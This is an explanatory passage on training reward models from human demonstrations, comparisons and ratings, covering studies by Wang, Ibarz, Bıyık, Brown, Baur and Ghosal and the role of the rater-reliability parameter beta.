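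Agreement on the comparisons, corrected for chance, was 0.49 before the researchers cleaned the data. They then kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.88. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings had reached 0.79.

Selecting the judgments that agree necessarily raises agreement, so 0.88 describes the cleaned dataset. 0.49 is a better measure of how much people agreed when they judged these answers.

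Comparisons seemed to pick up differences that were too small for the five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Chance could have produced some of these preferences, because raters had to choose. Three people who pick "slightly better" at random will all choose the same response a quarter of the time. With five such people, at least three will always match, and the cleaning step keeps the three that match. The 45.5% figure therefore probably overestimates how often the scale misses a real difference.

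Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested these models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions that each require picking the better of two responses.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
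| Ratings, then plain comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The researchers weighted each comparison by the strength of the preference, multiplying the usual Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One strong preference therefore counts as much in training the reward model as three slight ones.

Ratings did slightly better than plain comparisons, even though the test consists of comparisons. The gap nearly closed when the comparisons included how strongly raters preferred one response. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback format matters less than whether training uses everything the raters recorded. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that ratings did better than comparisons when students judged translations.

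The best result in the table came from combining ratings with comparisons that included the strength of the preference. Adding plain comparisons to the ratings gave a slightly lower score than ratings alone. A score near 93 on 2,985 questions has a margin of error of about one point, so the smaller gaps could be chance. The researchers' early results also suggested that ratings make poor substitutes for comparisons. When they converted ratings into comparisons by checking which response had scored higher, the resulting Bradley-Terry models were worse.

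### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

The most common way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to train on demonstrations first and comparisons second, as InstructGPT did with example answers and rankings. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what each stage contributes, using nine video games. They trained a policy to imitate recordings of an expert playing, then trained it further with Christiano and colleagues' method, collecting comparisons of short clips throughout. This second stage also kept training the policy on the expert's recordings so that it would retain what it had learned from them. A person provided the demonstrations, but in most runs a program made the comparisons using the game's true score, which the system had no access to.

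With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat cloning alone in seven of the nine games. In *Pong* and *Enduro*, its policies outperformed human players, which they could not have done by copying a person perfectly.

Demonstrations made a large difference in four games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone led to no progress. A player has to do many things right before anything good happens in these games, and a system that acts at random almost never gets that far. Raters can only compare what the system does, so they have nothing useful to choose between. In *Q\*bert*, the system did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

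A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, brought a significant improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. In *Enduro*, demonstrations made performance worse because the expert played rather badly.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the combined method with contractors making the comparisons. The results were similar to those when a program made them in most games, but better in *Beamrider* and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the system seemed to be heading somewhere promising, although they were told to judge only the outcome. The reward model learned to reward those movements for their own sake, and the policy got stuck repeating them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors also penalized the system for dying, which the game's score does not, so some of the difference comes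 from a disagreement about the goal rather than rater error.

### Is that the right order?

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for collecting demonstrations before comparisons. It treats a demonstration as something the person gives without being asked anything specific, so it contains the same information whenever it arrives. In a comparison, the robot chooses which two options to show, so it can use what it has already learned. If a demonstration has made clear that a towel should be neat, the robot can use its questions to learn how slow is too slow.

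They state as a theorem that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. The argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it assumes that choosing the most informative question each time gives the most informative series, which is not always true.

In simulations with 100 randomly chosen rewards per task, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration mattered more than putting it first. In another set of simulations, the researchers measured how many questions it took to learn the reward equally well with and without a demonstration.

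| Simulated task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration saved 10 to 25 questions. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one helped further with the spacecraft and, early on, with driving. It slowed learning with the robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, because three mediocre demonstrations raised the probability the robot assigned to a slightly wrong reward.

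Bıyık and colleagues also tested the method with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained the robot twice. In one version, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and the robot inferred a reward from those alone. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated teacher would do about equally well either way.

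People judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and more of them wanted to use that system again. Many had struggled to steer the arm. Some of the rewards learned from demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding the block that the arm didn't try to reach the goal when the researchers moved the block closer to the robot.

People didn't find the combined system easier to use, however. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and some questions showed two movements that were hard to tell apart. The researchers later switched to questions chosen for how much information the answer was likely to give, and participants in a further study found those easier. The 15-person study had no comparisons-only version, so it shows that replacing four demonstrations with 15 comparisons helped, but not how much the remaining demonstration contributed.

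In the same framework, engineers assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when even the best remaining question has an expected value below its penalty.

### Learning to do better than the demonstrator

Cloning copies a demonstrator's best and worst work alike, but ranking the demonstrations shows which are better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ranked a set of demonstrations from worst to best and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model to give short clips from better demonstrations a higher total reward. They then trained a policy by trial and error to earn that reward.

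Suppose three people fold a towel in 60, 45 and 30 seconds, and someone ranks the faster folds higher. A policy trained to imitate all three will take between 30 and 60 seconds. A reward model trained on the ranking can learn to reward speed, in which case it will give a 20-second fold a higher reward than any of the three.

On simulated robots and Atari games, the trained policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Most of those demonstrations came from partly trained programs and were ranked by their true scores, so the result is better evidence of how well the method works than of how well people would rank one another's demonstrations.

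This approach is also most vulnerable when it extrapolates. If the people who folded faster also pulled harder on the towel, the ranking fits "pull harder" as well as it fits "be quick". Both explanations fit all three demonstrations and lead to different behavior only when the robot goes beyond them. Raters comparing the robot's own attempts would catch the mistake, because they would see the torn towel.

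Ibarz and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea. They paired clips of the expert with clips of the newly cloned policy and automatically recorded the expert's clip as the better one. This required no human time and improved results in three games that are hard to explore, including *Private Eye*, where ordinary comparisons had made the cloned policy worse. In *Breakout*, the automatic labels taught the system to prefer mediocre play, because the expert never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

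### One reward from several kinds of feedback

Engineers can also train on all the kinds of feedback at once. The easy way is to train one reward model per kind and average their predictions. Metz and colleagues did this with their six kinds. The averaged predictions worked as well as the best single kind for one running robot, but for a walking robot they were no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

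Averaging has two weaknesses. The first is that the models may use different scales, so one with large numbers can dominate the average. Metz and colleagues corrected for this by standardising each model's predictions. The second is harder to fix. A model trained on demonstrations has no data on situations that no demonstrator visited, but its predictions there count as much as those another model bases on solid evidence. Metz and colleagues tried giving less weight to models whose predictions had high estimated uncertainty, but they suspect that these estimates were unreliable.

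Baur and colleagues train a single reward model instead. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how likely a person is to give it under a particular reward: the noisy-choice model for demonstrations, Bradley-Terry for comparisons and ordered logit for ratings. Training then looks for the reward that makes all the feedback likely at once:

loss = −log P(demonstrations) − log P(comparisons) − log P(ratings)

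(The full version adds stop signals and two terms that keep training stable.)

In the towel example from the first section, one choice of the neat fold, with beta at 1, raised the probability that the person cares about neatness from 50% to 73%. If that choice was a demonstration and the person also picks the neat fold in a comparison, the two together raise the probability to 88%. The formulas determine how much a demonstration counts relative to a comparison, so nobody has to decide that separately.

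In the simulated tests, the joint model worked much better than averaging separate reward models. It scored 100 against 54.9 on the cliff grid, 95.3 against 47.3 on the trap grid, and 93.5 against 59.9 on the spacecraft task. Averaging came close only on the grid with a sparse reward, where it scored 94.1 against the joint model's 100.

### How much should each kind count?

The joint method still has to weight the kinds of feedback, and it does this through beta, the person's assumed reliability. People may be reliable at comparing but not at demonstrating, or the reverse, so each kind of feedback needs its own beta.

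Suppose a person cares about neatness, but the gripper slips and the demonstration shows the quick, loose fold. If the engineers assume a beta of 1 for demonstrations, that fold multiplies the odds that the person cares about speed by 2.7. One comparison in favour of the neat fold, also with a beta of 1, cancels it out. If they assume a beta of 5 for demonstrations, the same fold multiplies the odds by 148, and it takes five such comparisons to cancel it out.

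Bıyık and colleagues guarded against this by setting beta for demonstrations to 0.02 in most of their experiments, versus 1 for comparisons. The low value is a sensible precaution with a robot arm that is awkward to control, but it was a guess, and it would give too little weight to good demonstrations from a skilled operator.

Misjudging the reliability of demonstrations did serious damage in Baur and colleagues' simulations. They made one kind of feedback much noisier than the reward model assumed and left the others unchanged. When comparisons, ratings or stop signals were noisy, the combination of all four kinds still scored at least 90 on all three grids. When demonstrations were noisy, its score fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid, from 100 to 50 on the sparse-reward grid, and from 95 to 73 on the grid with the trap. On the first two grids, making all four kinds noisy was about as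 bad as making only the demonstrations noisy.

This happened with only one demonstration among hundreds of other items. A likely reason is that the formula for demonstrations multiplies the probabilities of every action. If the model assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator and the actions are close to random, every step counts as strong evidence for something false, whereas a bad comparison can mislead the model only once.

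Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring beta instead of assuming it. The engineers tell a person what to aim for, ask for feedback, and see how often the person gets it right. For a comparison between two options whose true rewards are known:

beta = log(share of correct choices ÷ share of wrong choices) ÷ gap in reward

If someone told to prefer neat folds picks the neater one 90% of the time, and the gap is 1, beta is about 2.2. In the study's simulations, 20 such pieces of feedback were enough for a useful estimate. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own, which may not hold outside a laboratory.

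Beta also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative only when people were reliable. When people were unreliable, comparisons were more informative, even when both kinds of feedback had the same beta. The researchers had expected demonstrations to be the most informative because a demonstrator chooses among every possible trajectory.

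Extending the towel example shows why. Suppose there are 98 ways to leave the towel in a heap, each worth 0, as well as the neat fold and the loose one. With beta at 1, a demonstrator produces one of the two folds only 9% of the time. The rest of the time they produce a heap, which doesn't help the engineers tell whether the goal is neatness or speed. A comparison between the two folds always helps, and it conveys 0.16 bits, about ten times as much as a demonstration does on average. With beta at 5, the demonstrator almost never produces a heap, and a demonstration is about as informative as a comparison. It can then be more informative if there are more than two possible goals, since a comparison can't convey more than one bit.

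For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues object to always starting with demonstrations and then refining with comparisons. Their results don't contradict the theorem about order, which applies when engineers will collect both anyway. When engineers have to choose what to ask for next, and the person is bad at demonstrating, it may be better to start with a comparison.

They tested this with seven people, who moved a marker around a grid with slippery controls. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. To learn each goal, the system estimated beta from the other four. Compared with setting beta to 1 for everything, this improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference to those learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of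 feedback to request. Because the researchers made demonstrating hard on purpose, the study doesn't show how often people are worse at demonstrating than at comparing.

An accurate beta can't correct every kind of error. In further simulations, Ghosal and colleagues gave the demonstrators consistent biases. Estimating beta helped when demonstrators were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they overestimated the chance of a good outcome. Such a demonstrator may walk along the edge of a cliff because they don't expect to slip, and a learner given only an estimate of how often they make mistakes can still infer that they don't mind falling.
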